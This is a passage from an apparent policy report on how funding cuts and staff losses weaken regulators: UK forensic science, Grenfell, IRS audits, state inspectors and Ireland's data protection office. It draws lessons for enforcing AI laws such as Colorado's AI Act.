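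Miller's committee said in July 2011 that the government had not properly considered how closing the Forensic Science Service would affect research, or whether private firms could take on so much work. It asked for at least six more months before the closure (UK Parliament, *MPs criticise government plans for Forensic Science Service closure*, 2011). The service closed in March 2012 as planned. A year later the committee warned that the government still had no strategy for forensic science (UK Parliament, *Forensic science changes could jeopardise criminal justice system*, 2013).

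The private market then had three serious failures between 2017 and 2019. In 2017 police began investigating whether staff at Randox Testing Services in Manchester had manipulated drug test results. More than 10,000 cases needed review, and courts later overturned dozens of drug-driving convictions. Key Forensic Services went into administration in January 2018, and police forces had to pay to keep its laboratories open. In June 2019 a ransomware attack disabled systems at Eurofins, the largest supplier, and police temporarily stopped sending it work.

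Public ownership would not have prevented every error. The state service had missed blood on a suspect's shoe after the murder of ten-year-old Damilola Taylor in 2000, and a private laboratory later found it. The larger mistake was to leave the market without an enforceable standard. The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales had no legal power to make laboratories follow its rules until 2023, eleven years after the state service closed. Ontario had also handed testing to private laboratories before it wrote binding rules for them.

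In 2019 a House of Lords committee found that budget cuts and reorganisation had put forensic laboratories under extreme pressure, and that research was under-resourced and uncoordinated. Its report, *Forensic science and the criminal justice system*, recommended a National Institute for Forensic Science. The committee repeated this recommendation in February 2026.

By then Eurofins supplied over 80 per cent of the forensic work that police bought from outside, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*. The committee feared that the regulator might hesitate to punish a company the courts could not do without. It also found that expertise in fibre and footprint analysis was close to disappearing, because police ordered too few of these tests to keep them profitable. Fibre evidence had been essential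 to solving the 1993 murder of Stephen Lawrence. A forensic scientist told the UK Parliament that fewer than five people with experience of the most complex historical cases were left.

The government has since proposed a national forensic service, though the committee called the plans extremely vague. A private market for AI testing could lose skills in a similar way. Developers would pay for routine tests before each release. But a test for a rare danger might have no buyers for years, and the people who knew how to run it would find other work.

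### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London, killed 72 people. The flames spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding that the council's housing manager had added during a recent refurbishment. Many people saw the fire as a result of austerity. The Fire Brigades Union blamed political decisions driven by cuts, deregulation and privatisation, according to *The Grenfell Tower Fire*, a web page on regulation.

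The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, supports part of this argument. It blamed decades of failure by central government and the construction industry, including systematic dishonesty by firms that made and sold the cladding and insulation. It found that after a fatal fire in London in 2009, the coalition's drive to cut regulation so dominated the housing department that even matters of life and death were "ignored, delayed or disregarded". The inquiry also criticised commercial pressure on the people who checked buildings and products. Private building inspectors competed for business from the developers whose work they approved, and the inquiry doubted that anyone with a commercial interest should approve building work.

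The Grenfell Tower Inquiry did not conclude that cuts to regulators' budgets caused the fire. There was some evidence of strain, as the council surveyor who checked the refurbishment told the inquiry he had been handling more than 100 projects at once. But he also failed to question the choice of materials, and the official guidance on cladding had been defective for years before 2010.

The most damaging failure would have cost almost nothing to avoid. In 2001 a government-funded test of cladding panels with the same type of plastic core as those later used on Grenfell Tower ended in a violent fire. The department responsible for building regulations did not publish the result or tighten its guidance, although public spending was rising at the time. A public body that tests AI models could fail in the same way even with a full budget, if the department above it could keep an alarming result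 private.

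## Audits of the largest taxpayers: the US Internal Revenue Service since 2010

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects nearly 95 per cent of American federal revenue. Most taxpayers work out what they owe, and the IRS audits a small share of their returns. These audits are a useful guide to other kinds of oversight because the agency counts them every year and records their findings in dollars. Although the audits bring in more than they cost, Congress cut their funding through most of the 2010s while trying to reduce the deficit.

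### A saving that loses money

Between 2010 and 2018, Congress cut the Internal Revenue Service's funding by 20 per cent after inflation, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (2020). Sequestration in 2013 accounts for only part of this, because funding fell in real terms in every year except 2016. The account that pays for audits, debt collection and criminal investigations lost 29 per cent of its money and 31 per cent of its staff, about 15,000 people.

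The IRS estimated that between 2011 and 2013 taxpayers failed to pay $441 billion a year on time, or 16 per cent of what they owed, and that it later recovered about $60 billion of each year's total. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that spending another $20 billion on audits and collection over ten years would raise $61 billion. A second $20 billion would raise a further $42 billion, which is less than the first would raise but still more than twice the amount spent.

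Congress's accounting rules hide much of this. In formal cost estimates of bills that give the IRS more money for enforcement, the rules count the extra spending but not the extra tax. A smaller annual budget therefore looks like a saving. Wamhoff (2020), in *Congressional Budget Office Confirms That IRS Budget Cuts Lose Money*, complained that lawmakers had defended the cuts as saving money when the cuts made the deficit larger. Wamhoff writes for a think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, but the official estimates support him on this point.

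Congress probably cut the IRS's budget for political reasons as well as to save money. In 2013 the IRS admitted singling out conservative groups that had applied for tax-exempt status, and many Republicans in Congress wanted a smaller agency after that.

### Where audit rates fell most

The audit rate is the number of audits the IRS closes in a year divided by the number of returns it received the year before.

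| Taxpayers | Audit rate, 2010 | Audit rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Individuals with income under $200,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Individuals with income over $1 million | 8% | 3% |
| All corporations | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Corporations with assets under $10 million | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | almost 100% | about 50% |

Audit rates fell most steeply in proportional terms for people with incomes over $1 million, by 63 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those under $200,000. The rate for the largest corporations fell by about half, only slightly more than the rate for small ones, but the absolute drop was very large because the IRS had been auditing nearly all of the largest corporations. Agents often close several years of a company's returns together, which pushed the rate for this group above 100 per cent in 2012, so the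 trend is more reliable than the figure for any one year.

The extra tax that auditors recommended for people with incomes over $1 million fell from $5.7 billion to $1.9 billion. For all individuals and corporations together, it fell from $46 billion to $23 billion. More than a third of the individual audits in 2018 concerned the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Congress had been pressing agencies to reduce improper payments, and the credit was a prominent target.

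### Why complex audits are hard to replace

An audit of a wealthy person can take more than 250 hours, and an audit of a large corporation takes about 36 months on average, according to the Treasury Department. Revenue agents do this work, examining accounts at the taxpayer's home or business. IRS tax examiners, who receive about 85 hours of training in income tax law, check simpler matters by post.

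The IRS spends about 70 per cent of its budget on staff, so it responded to the cuts by freezing hiring in 2011 and paying people to retire early in 2012. Most of the later staff losses came from attrition. The total workforce fell by 22 per cent, but the number of revenue agents fell by 35 per cent and the number of revenue officers, who pursue the most difficult debts, fell by 48 per cent. A hiring freeze especially harms this kind of work because it leaves no trainees to replace the people who retire. When hiring resumes, recruits need long training before they can take on a complex case, which may itself last three years.

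Between 2010 and 2018, the total number of individual audits fell, but the share done by post hardly changed. Managers short of revenue agents did not shift towards letters, even though letters cost little and keep up the number of completed checks. Cheap automated checks also declined. The programme that compares tax returns with reports from employers and banks lost 40 per cent of its staff, and it closed 36 per cent fewer cases relative to the number of returns.

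Research by Michelle Nessa and colleagues, cited by the Congressional Budget Office, suggests that as its resources shrank, the IRS gave priority to auditing large companies with more questionable returns. The agency still collected less from large companies than it would have with more staff.

### What a dollar of auditing brings in

The strongest evidence on the value of the lost audits comes from *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025), which uses the agency's internal accounts and logs of individual audits to compare what audits cost with what they raised. For returns from tax years 2010 to 2014, each dollar spent on audits initially raised $2.17 on average. Two of the economists, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), give an initial return of $3.20 per dollar for people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income. Auditing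 this group cost more, but the extra tax more than covered the extra cost.

If an agency drops its least useful audits first, the average return per audit overstates the revenue lost. Boning and colleagues therefore looked at the 40 per cent fall in audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. The audits that the IRS dropped would have raised about as much as the average audit and cost less, because some costs are shared across all audits.

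They then estimated how an audit changes what a person pays in later years. They used audits that the IRS had assigned at random, because taxpayers picked for suspicious returns would probably have behaved differently from others anyway, making a comparison unfair. The effect on later payments was worth at least three times the initial revenue. With this effect included, an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes returned more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

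The $12 figure depends heavily on deterrence, the most disputed part of the estimate. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office judged the evidence on how audits change behaviour inconclusive, and reported that people with higher incomes generally do not declare more after an audit. Boning and colleagues later found a fairly consistent effect at all income levels, and their result carries more weight than most earlier work because it uses random selection. Even without deterrence, audits near the top of the income distribution would have brought in about three times what they cost.

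Trostle (2023) points out in *Costs and benefits of tax audits* that the study covers in-person audits of individuals, so its figures do not apply to corporations. Earlier research on companies is less encouraging. Some reduced their tax more aggressively immediately after an audit, probably because they did not expect another one soon. But companies paid a higher effective tax rate when the overall chance of an audit rose.

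### The grant of 2022

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a large law on climate, health and tax, with no Republican votes. The act gave the IRS $79.4 billion on top of its annual budget, to spend by September 2031. About $45.6 billion of this was for enforcement, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to raise $204 billion.

Republicans won the House that November, and Congress took back the first $1.4 billion in June 2023 in a deal to raise the federal borrowing limit. The 2024 budget took another $20.2 billion, bringing forward a $10 billion cut that the parties had planned for later, according to Equitable Growth's *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS is bad*. A continuing resolution for the rest of 2025 took another $20.2 billion. In 2026 Congress took $11.7 billion from the part of the grant that pays for technology and other support.

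In September, the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) reported that $26 billion of the original grant had survived (*Snapshot*, 2026). Congress had removed 92 per cent of the enforcement money, and the IRS had spent nearly all the rest. The Congressional Budget Office expected the 2026 cut alone to reduce revenue by $38.6 billion by 2035, more than three times the size of the cut.

The grant helped while it lasted. The number of audit and collection staff rose from 20,098 to 27,217 in the year to September 2024, and the revenue from audits rose by 41 per cent. The grant also kept critical work going when annual appropriations lapsed in October 2025 and February 2026. But the agency had planned to spend the money over nine years, so most of it was still unspent when a new Congress wanted savings. Spending it faster would have protected more of it from Congress, but the agency could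 not have trained recruits any faster and would have had to pay them from other funds once the grant ran out.

The grant was also meant to add to the annual budget, not replace it. IRS officials told TIGTA that they had used about $5.1 billion of it to cover gaps in annual funding, mostly for pay and running existing computer systems. A legislature can therefore reduce the value of a multi-year grant without taking any of it back, by holding down the annual budget and leaving the grant to cover the shortfall.

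### A third of the revenue agents leave

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. It offered IRS employees months of paid leave if they resigned, and sent dismissal notices to 7,315 recent recruits, though courts later reversed many of the dismissals. By January 2026, 31,273 people, about 30 per cent of the agency's staff, had left, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). They included a third of the revenue agents.

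Departures were heaviest among the oldest and youngest employees. The IRS lost 40 per cent of its employees aged 55 or over and 43 per cent of those under 25, and with them many of its most experienced staff and their possible successors. From September 2025 it hired or reassigned 2,287 people to serve taxpayers, nearly all of them to answer telephones. It also ordered 1,173 existing employees to help with this work, more than half of them in senior or specialist grades.

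By January the agency had 17,517 audit and collection staff, fewer than before its 2024 hiring, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The IRS opened 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025. Its small-business and self-employed division stopped opening audits in March and did not resume before the fiscal year ended in September. Revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026).

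The largest corporations were an exception, as the Treasury Department's count of new audits shows.

| Audits opened | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 target | 2027 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income individuals | 4,326 | 4,052 | 3,692 | 2,264 | 2,486 |
| Partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 | 2,932 | 2,248 |
| Corporations with assets of $250 million or more | 1,400 | 1,263 | 1,483 | 1,614 | 1,593 |

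New audits of large corporations rose by 17 per cent in 2025. In *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis warned clients that a small number of corporate audits were still producing very large tax adjustments. Managers can evidently protect a small group of valuable audits during a severe cut, but it is less clear whether they can finish them. These audits take 36 months, so most of those that began in 2025 will end in 2028. The adjustments that the firm described probably came from work that began before the staff left.

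Much of the decline is not visible in total enforcement revenue, which fell by only 5 per cent in 2025, to $93.8 billion, because the IRS had restarted the automated collection notices it paused during the pandemic. Treasury officials then reported a 12 per cent rise in the first five months of fiscal year 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. These notices recover debts and missing returns that the agency already knows about, but they are much less useful for finding income that a partnership has hidden.

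The cuts of 2025 had little to do with a shortage of money. In its 2027 budget request, the White House called the IRS "bloated" and accused it of acting against the American people (quoted in Federal News Network, *Trump's 2027 budget request doubles down on agency reorganizations panned by Congress*, 2026). The request would cut the agency's annual appropriation from $11.2 billion to $9.8 billion and its enforcement staff by 17 per cent, but increase taxpayer service staff by 5 per cent.

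The agency acknowledged in its budget document that without modernisation it would be "unable to sustain performance with a reduced headcount", Government Executive (2026) reported. Yet by March 2026 it had cancelled 167 contracts connected with the 2022 grant, most for information technology, and had lost 29 per cent of its technology staff.

Congress may not agree to the request. The Treasury Department also asked for $9.8 billion for 2026, and Congress appropriated $11.2 billion, though the same law took the $11.7 billion from the grant. For 2027, a House committee has backed a cut to enforcement, according to CFO Brew's *IRS enforcement could see big cuts in 2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began.

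### A few very large developers

An AI auditor's hardest work would also be concentrated in a few companies, the ones that build the most advanced models. Checking whether one of them ran the safety tests it promised could take months of going through its training records and internal messages and talking to its engineers. If the few staff able to do this left, the auditor could still send questionnaires to dozens of smaller firms and report more audits than the year before. Readers of its published figures would see the problem only if it listed the largest developers separately.

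Americans report their wages accurately because employers send the IRS the same figures. Most underreporting involves income that no one else reports, such as business profits. An AI developer's internal test results are closer to business profits, because no one else reports them. If developers also behave like the companies that grew bolder after an audit, checks at unpredictable times would work better than one thorough visit every few years.

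The comparison is weaker in other respects. The IRS chooses among millions of returns, whereas an AI body might be able to examine every major developer with a few dozen specialists, so a small cut would not necessarily lower its audit rate. Tax law also usually gives an answer in dollars, while an AI audit raises no revenue apart from an occasional fine. No one has comparable figures for what an AI audit yields, because its main benefit is the harm it prevents. An AI body facing cuts therefore could not tell a finance ministry that each dollar saved would cost three in lost revenue, as the IRS could, and even the IRS lost funding.

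## American states: pollution and workplace inspectors, and Colorado's AI law

Every American state has an agency that enforces pollution law, and about half run their own workplace safety inspections. These agencies do similar work under the same federal laws but with very different budgets, so researchers can compare them statistically. Downturns can also reduce their funding, because most states must balance their budgets. Colorado, which in 2024 passed the first broad state law on AI, faced a budget shortfall before the law took effect.

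### Losing staff and losing money

Park and Liang (2024), in *The effectiveness-equity tradeoff when resources decline*, studied how state agencies enforced the Clean Air Act between 2012 and 2019. They compared changes in each agency's spending and staffing with its enforcement in census block groups, which are areas about the size of a small neighbourhood. Staff cuts reduced enforcement more than spending cuts did. Park and Liang suggest that this is because experienced staff are hard to replace and take their knowledge with them when they leave.

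Agencies that lost money could still choose where to cut back. As spending cuts deepened, they inspected more in areas with many violations and less in areas with few, and they largely kept up inspections in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Agencies that lost staff made these adjustments much less, or not at all. The study cannot fully separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of political opposition to regulation, since a governor who dislikes regulation may both cut an agency's staff and discourage the remaining inspectors from using their powers.

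Choi and Lee (2024), in *Diminishing Regulatory Capacity and Corporate Political Disengagement*, dealt with part of this problem by studying vacancies. They compared the number of posts that legislatures had funded at environmental agencies in 19 states with the number of people working there from 2000 to 2019. The gap mostly reflected local staffing problems, such as low pay, and did not follow changes in party control. The agencies employed about 1,000 people on average. When the gap widened by 38 posts, state inspections of firms handling toxic chemicals fell by about 2.3 per cent, while penalties and other enforcement actions showed no clear change.

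Inspections therefore fell by less than staffing, which was down by almost 4 per cent. The estimate may be too low, because some of the vacant posts probably involved other work. Firms still seem to have noticed the vacancies. They gave about 2 per cent less to state legislators' campaigns, perhaps because they needed less help with the regulator. None of this would appear in a budget, because the legislature had approved money for every empty post.

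### Inspectors in a weak economy

A recession can also change what inspectors do once they arrive. Jung and Makowsky (2013), in *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations*, analysed 1.6 million workplace inspections between 1990 and 2010. State inspectors carried out 60 per cent of them, and federal OSHA inspectors did the rest.

For each additional percentage point of unemployment in a state, the chance that an inspection found a violation fell by 1.6 percentage points. Jung and Makowsky found this pattern only among state inspectors. If it held in a severe recession that raised unemployment by five points, state inspectors would find violations in about 8 fewer of every 100 inspections.

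Sympathy for struggling local firms is a better explanation for why state inspectors found fewer violations in a slump than a real improvement in safety. In interviews from the 1980s that Jung and Makowsky cite, safety officials said they worried about adding to unemployment. Workplaces may become safer in a slump, because firms run fewer shifts and take on fewer inexperienced workers, but federal inspectors should then have found fewer violations too. But once state inspectors had recorded a violation, they were slightly more likely to issue a fine when unemployment was high.

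Fines depended more on politics. Under Republican presidents, federal inspectors were 7 percentage points less likely to fine a firm they had found in violation, and their initial fines were 55 per cent smaller. For state inspectors, whose programmes OSHA oversees, the differences were 9 points and 68 per cent. These estimates are less reliable than the one for unemployment, which varied between states within every year. The presidency changed party only three times in the period, and the statistical model already allows for differences between years, so little variation is left for measuring a president's effect.

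Enforcement thus varied with both the economy and politics, but at different stages. The unemployment result is more troubling for AI oversight, because a protected budget would not prevent that loss of enforcement. A state official investigating an AI developer during a crash might hesitate in the same way if the firm employed thousands of local people.

### Fifteen years of state budgets

The Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, collected budget and staffing figures from state documents for 2010 to 2024. *State of Decline* (Kelderman, Pelton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 states cut their environmental agencies' inflation-adjusted budgets by a combined $1.4 billion, or about a third. Thirty-one states cut a combined 3,725 posts, about 13 per cent of the jobs at those agencies. The other 23 states raised their budgets by far more in total, though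 California accounts for over two-thirds of that increase.

| State | Change in budget after inflation, 2010–2024 | Change in staff, 2010–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | −71% | −17% |
| South Dakota | −61% | +3% |
| Connecticut | −51% | −26% |
| Texas | −33% | −2% |
| North Carolina | −32% | −32% |
| Louisiana | −26% | −24% |
| Missouri (staff to 2023) | +68% | −20% |
| Colorado | +111% | +87% |
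| California | +364% | +61% |

The budgets are a poor guide to staffing. South Dakota's agency lost three-fifths of its budget but gained a few employees, while Missouri's budget rose by two-thirds as its staff fell by a fifth. This is probably partly because many grants pay for particular projects, such as removing chemicals from drinking water, and do little for permits and inspections. Staffing figures are a better warning sign of weaker enforcement, because losing staff reduces enforcement more than losing money does.

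Comparing two years so far apart cannot isolate the effect of the 2008 recession, and some 2010 budgets may have included temporary federal stimulus money. Individual states show more clearly how cuts begin and why they last. North Carolina's legislature cut the environment department's budget during the recession as part of savings across the state government. Sorg, a reporter for Inside Climate News, writes that the legislature never fully restored the money when the economy recovered, and that a reorganisation in 2015 makes the size of the cut hard to measure.

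North Carolina's cuts began with a recession and lasted partly because of politics. In Louisiana politics came first, and a shortage of money then made the cuts hard to reverse. Almost all of them came under Governor Bobby Jindal, who boasted in a 2015 presidential debate that the state had 30,000 fewer bureaucrats than when he took office. His Democratic successor inherited a budget shortfall of more than $1 billion and a Republican legislature, and staffing recovered by only a few per cent.

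Meanwhile, the number of industrial sites with air pollution permits rose by 29 per cent in Louisiana and 15 per cent in Texas between 2016 and 2024. The Texas agency kept almost the same number of staff, but 30 per cent had less than two years' experience. It took an average of 351 days to process an enforcement case, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Report Describes Deep Environmental Cuts, State by State*. The agency said that cases had begun to move faster as it filled vacancies.

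Income from industry did not always help. North Carolina charges large polluters partly by the ton, and the tonnage it could bill fell by 54 per cent in a decade as the air became cleaner. The state's 300 or so largest sources still needed inspections, so the legislature raised the fee in 2024. Louisiana lets companies pay the overtime of officials who agree to review their permit applications faster, but this money funds only work that the companies want done.

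### Do inspections prevent harm?

Losing inspections matters only if they make firms behave better. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that state inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent after the inspections (plausible range 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. They found no loss of jobs or sales.

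Inspectors chose the workplaces at random, but the economists did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. This meant it was not a true randomised trial, so a U.S. Department of Labor review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the study's causal evidence as moderate.

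The same economists later studied a federal programme in which OSHA used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, reports smaller effects. It uses the analysis that the economists had specified in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces. Being selected in the lottery reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over about four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. For workplaces that OSHA inspected, the reduction was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

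The lower estimate is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces that it had not initially chosen. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented on the lower estimate and about $1,400 on the higher one. Neither estimate includes any injuries prevented at firms that took more care because an inspector might come.

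Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. This partly supports British ministers' argument after 2010 that fewer, better-chosen inspections could protect workers just as well. But an agency would still need good injury records and people able to analyse them, and a general budget cut may remove those too.

Air pollution is the main counter-example, because it continued to decline as federal enforcement fell. Inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fell from about 11,000 in 2013 to 8,500 in 2024, and the civil cases it sent to the Justice Department fell from a peak of 327 under President Obama to 60. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* suggests several reasons why pollution still declined, including the move of factories to China and the replacement of coal with cheap gas.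 The EPA may also have concentrated on the worst offenders, and some states enforced the law vigorously themselves.

Polluters also faced pressures that did not depend on inspectors. Firms have to report their emissions publicly, and federal law lets citizens sue those that exceed the limits. Inspections may still have mattered, because nobody knows how much faster pollution would have fallen with more of them. But the pollution record suggests that a regulator can shrink for years without obvious harm if outsiders can see what firms are doing and take them to court. Outsiders have far less information about AI systems, and Colorado's law left enforcement to public officials.

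### A law with no enforcement budget

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those companies also had to assess each system's effects, manage its risks and tell people when it played a part in a decision about them. The duties were to begin in February 2026, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

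The legislature gave the attorney general no new money to enforce the Act. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), the official estimate of the Act's cost, predicted minimal extra enforcement work, which the state's Department of Law could handle within its existing budget. The department would rank AI cases alongside its other complaints about deceptive business practices. The note also assumed that companies would obey the law and that few cases would reach the courts.

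The courts disagreed about the cost for a different reason. They asked for about $674,000 and 7.6 staff in the first year, mainly because they thought the Act would apply to software used by their own probation service, a reading the fiscal note rejected. After the courts had asked for seven posts for this purpose, legislators funded half a post in 2025. Because Colorado was itself a large user of automated systems, complying with its own law looked more expensive than enforcing it.

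An unfunded duty like this is hard to cut because it has no budget line, but a recession could still weaken it. Complaints about debt collectors and fraud would probably rise as people lost jobs, while bias in hiring software produces few complaints because most applicants never learn of it. The attorney general could give AI cases low priority without announcing a change of policy.

### The special session of August 2025

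Colorado Governor Jared Polis called legislators back to the capitol in August 2025 after a new federal tax law reduced the state's expected revenue. The economy was not in recession, but state forecasters expected the general reserve to end the fiscal year $692 million to $783 million below the level that state law required, according to staff of the legislature's Joint Budget Committee (JBC Staff, 2025). Polis also put the state's AI Act on the agenda.

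A bill to replace the Act would have covered many more systems and required more disclosure. People affected by a decision would have received a list of 20 personal characteristics that had influenced it. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) estimated that the bill would apply to at least 19 of the state's own computer systems, and that the courts would have to send disclosures to about 71,000 people on probation each year. The total cost would have been at least $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million in the second, when the state would have needed almost 49 more staff. None of this money would have paid for enforcement against companies.

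Committee amendments raised the appropriation slightly, but legislators dropped the replacement and instead delayed the existing Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025). In its final estimate, Colorado Legislative Council Staff found that the delay would cost nothing.

| Version of the law | Appropriation for the first year | What the money was for |
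|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | $0 | — |
| Replacement bill as introduced, August 2025 | $4.2 million | State computer systems and courts |
| Replacement bill after amendments, August 2025 | $4.8 million | The same, plus two other departments |
| Delay, as passed in August 2025 | $0 | — |
| Replacement law, May 2026 | $46,190 | Writing rules |

### Why the Act never took effect

Polis signed a different replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Act was due to start. The new law, which begins on 1 January 2027, removes the general duty to prevent discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the law also drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Companies must still tell people when an automated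 system will influence an important decision. Someone who is turned down can ask for an explanation and a human review.

Until 2030, the attorney general must in most cases give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), issued eight days before the signing, estimated that the new law would require 0.4 of a lawyer's post for one year, to write the rules, and included nothing for investigations after that.

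A shortage of money explains part of this history. In August 2025 the state was looking for savings, which made a bill that needed 49 new staff unattractive. Officials also worried about the cost of the existing Act. A spokesperson quoted in Denver7's *Colorado's artificial intelligence law faces uncertain future* said that agencies would need extra funding unless legislators changed the Act, and that the courts now expected costs of at least $1.4 million. But the amended replacement bill would have cost less than 1 per cent of the gap in the reserve. The high price was also mostly that of the replacement, which was a reason to reject that bill but not to weaken the original Act.

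Objections to the Act predated the shortfall. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed it in 2024, and attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies argued the Act's burdens would lead firms to avoid Colorado. Federal pressure then grew, and on 27 April 2026, in a case brought by Elon Musk's company xAI, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the Act, or any amended version, until the state had written its rules and the court had issued a decision.

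Industry and political opposition therefore explains most of the outcome. The original Act required no enforcement appropriation, so repealing its main duties saved little on enforcement. The shortfall mattered mainly because it helped to defeat the more ambitious bill and gave the Act's opponents another five months. Legislators of both parties supported the 2026 law, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, after two years of argument about the original.

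The budget of Colorado's pollution agency more than doubled between 2010 and 2024 and the agency's staff grew by 87 per cent, so the state was willing to pay for regulation over a long period. The AI Act, by contrast, had no inspectors, no budget and no record of results that its supporters could defend.

### Who pays in California and New York

California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced models, a much smaller group than the businesses covered by Colorado's law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, charges developers no fee. The state's emergency services office receives their incident reports and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but both depend on the state budget to staff this work. Penalties are an unreliable source of funding because they raise no money when companies comply.

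New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025 and later amended, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services. The office is to recover its costs through assessments on large developers, much as the department already charges banks and insurers. Revenue from an assessment based on the regulator's costs should fall less in an AI crash than revenue from a percentage of developers' sales, if enough developers survive to pay it. The legislature still controls the spending because New York's constitution requires an appropriation before the state can pay money out of its funds.

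## European law, national budgets: Ireland's data protection office and the EU AI Act

In 2011, when Ireland was relying on emergency loans from the EU and the IMF, its data protection office had 22 staff and cost €1.5 million to run. The office was responsible for checking how Facebook treated its users outside the United States and Canada, because the company ran that part of its business from Dublin. Google and other American technology companies also had their European headquarters there. The EU's AI Act creates a similar risk, because it gives national authorities European duties that national budgets must pay for.

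### Cuts and a hiring freeze

Ireland's public finances were badly damaged after 2008 by a property crash and the rescue of the country's banks. The government froze most public hiring in March 2009, agreed to a bailout in late 2010 and left the bailout programme in December 2013. Billy Hawkes, the data protection commissioner, said in 2012 that his office had suffered a "huge cut" about three years earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commissioner sees 48% surge in number of complaints*. That puts the cut in about 2009, before the bailout, so the lenders did not impose it.

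The office's work was growing meanwhile. It received 1,161 complaints for investigation in 2011, up from 783 the year before, according to The Journal's *Data Commissioner dealt with record number of complaints in 2011*. It also carried out 28 audits. Hawkes said that as the state's development agency attracted companies like Facebook, there had been a tendency to underestimate what his office would need.

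In its annual report for 2011, the office called its finances and staffing unsustainable and warned that neglecting them would jeopardise investment in Ireland (McIntyre 2012, *Record numbers of complaints, data breaches and more*). The warning about investment was a shrewd argument to make to a government that badly needed jobs, but it did not bring quick relief. The Irish Times' *Extra data protection staff needed* reported that in 2012 the office still had 22 staff and a budget of less than €1.5 million. Hawkes said that without more resources, the office could not take on the larger role that a planned EU law would give it.

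### Auditing Facebook with borrowed help

At the start of 2011 the office told Facebook that it planned a general audit. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, meanwhile obtained a 1,222-page file of the data Facebook held on him. His group, Europe v Facebook, filed 22 complaints, and the office investigated them alongside the audit, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook faces up to the data commissioner*.

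The audit took three months and was the largest the office had done, The Journal (2012) reported. Deputy commissioner Gary Davis led it. University College Dublin gave technical support, according to William Fry's *Data Protection Commissioner releases annual report for 2011*. The audit also built on work by regulators in Canada, the United States, Germany and the Nordic countries, according to the library summary of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011). The office had far too few resources to examine such a company alone, so it relied on help from a university and the work of several foreign regulators.

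The 149-page report appeared just before Christmas 2011, and Facebook agreed to a list of "best practice" improvements. A review in July 2012 found that it had made most of them, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook Ireland complying with Data Protection Commissioner on recommendations* (2013). Facebook also switched off facial recognition for its European users that year. The small regulator obtained these changes by concentrating on one company for a few months.

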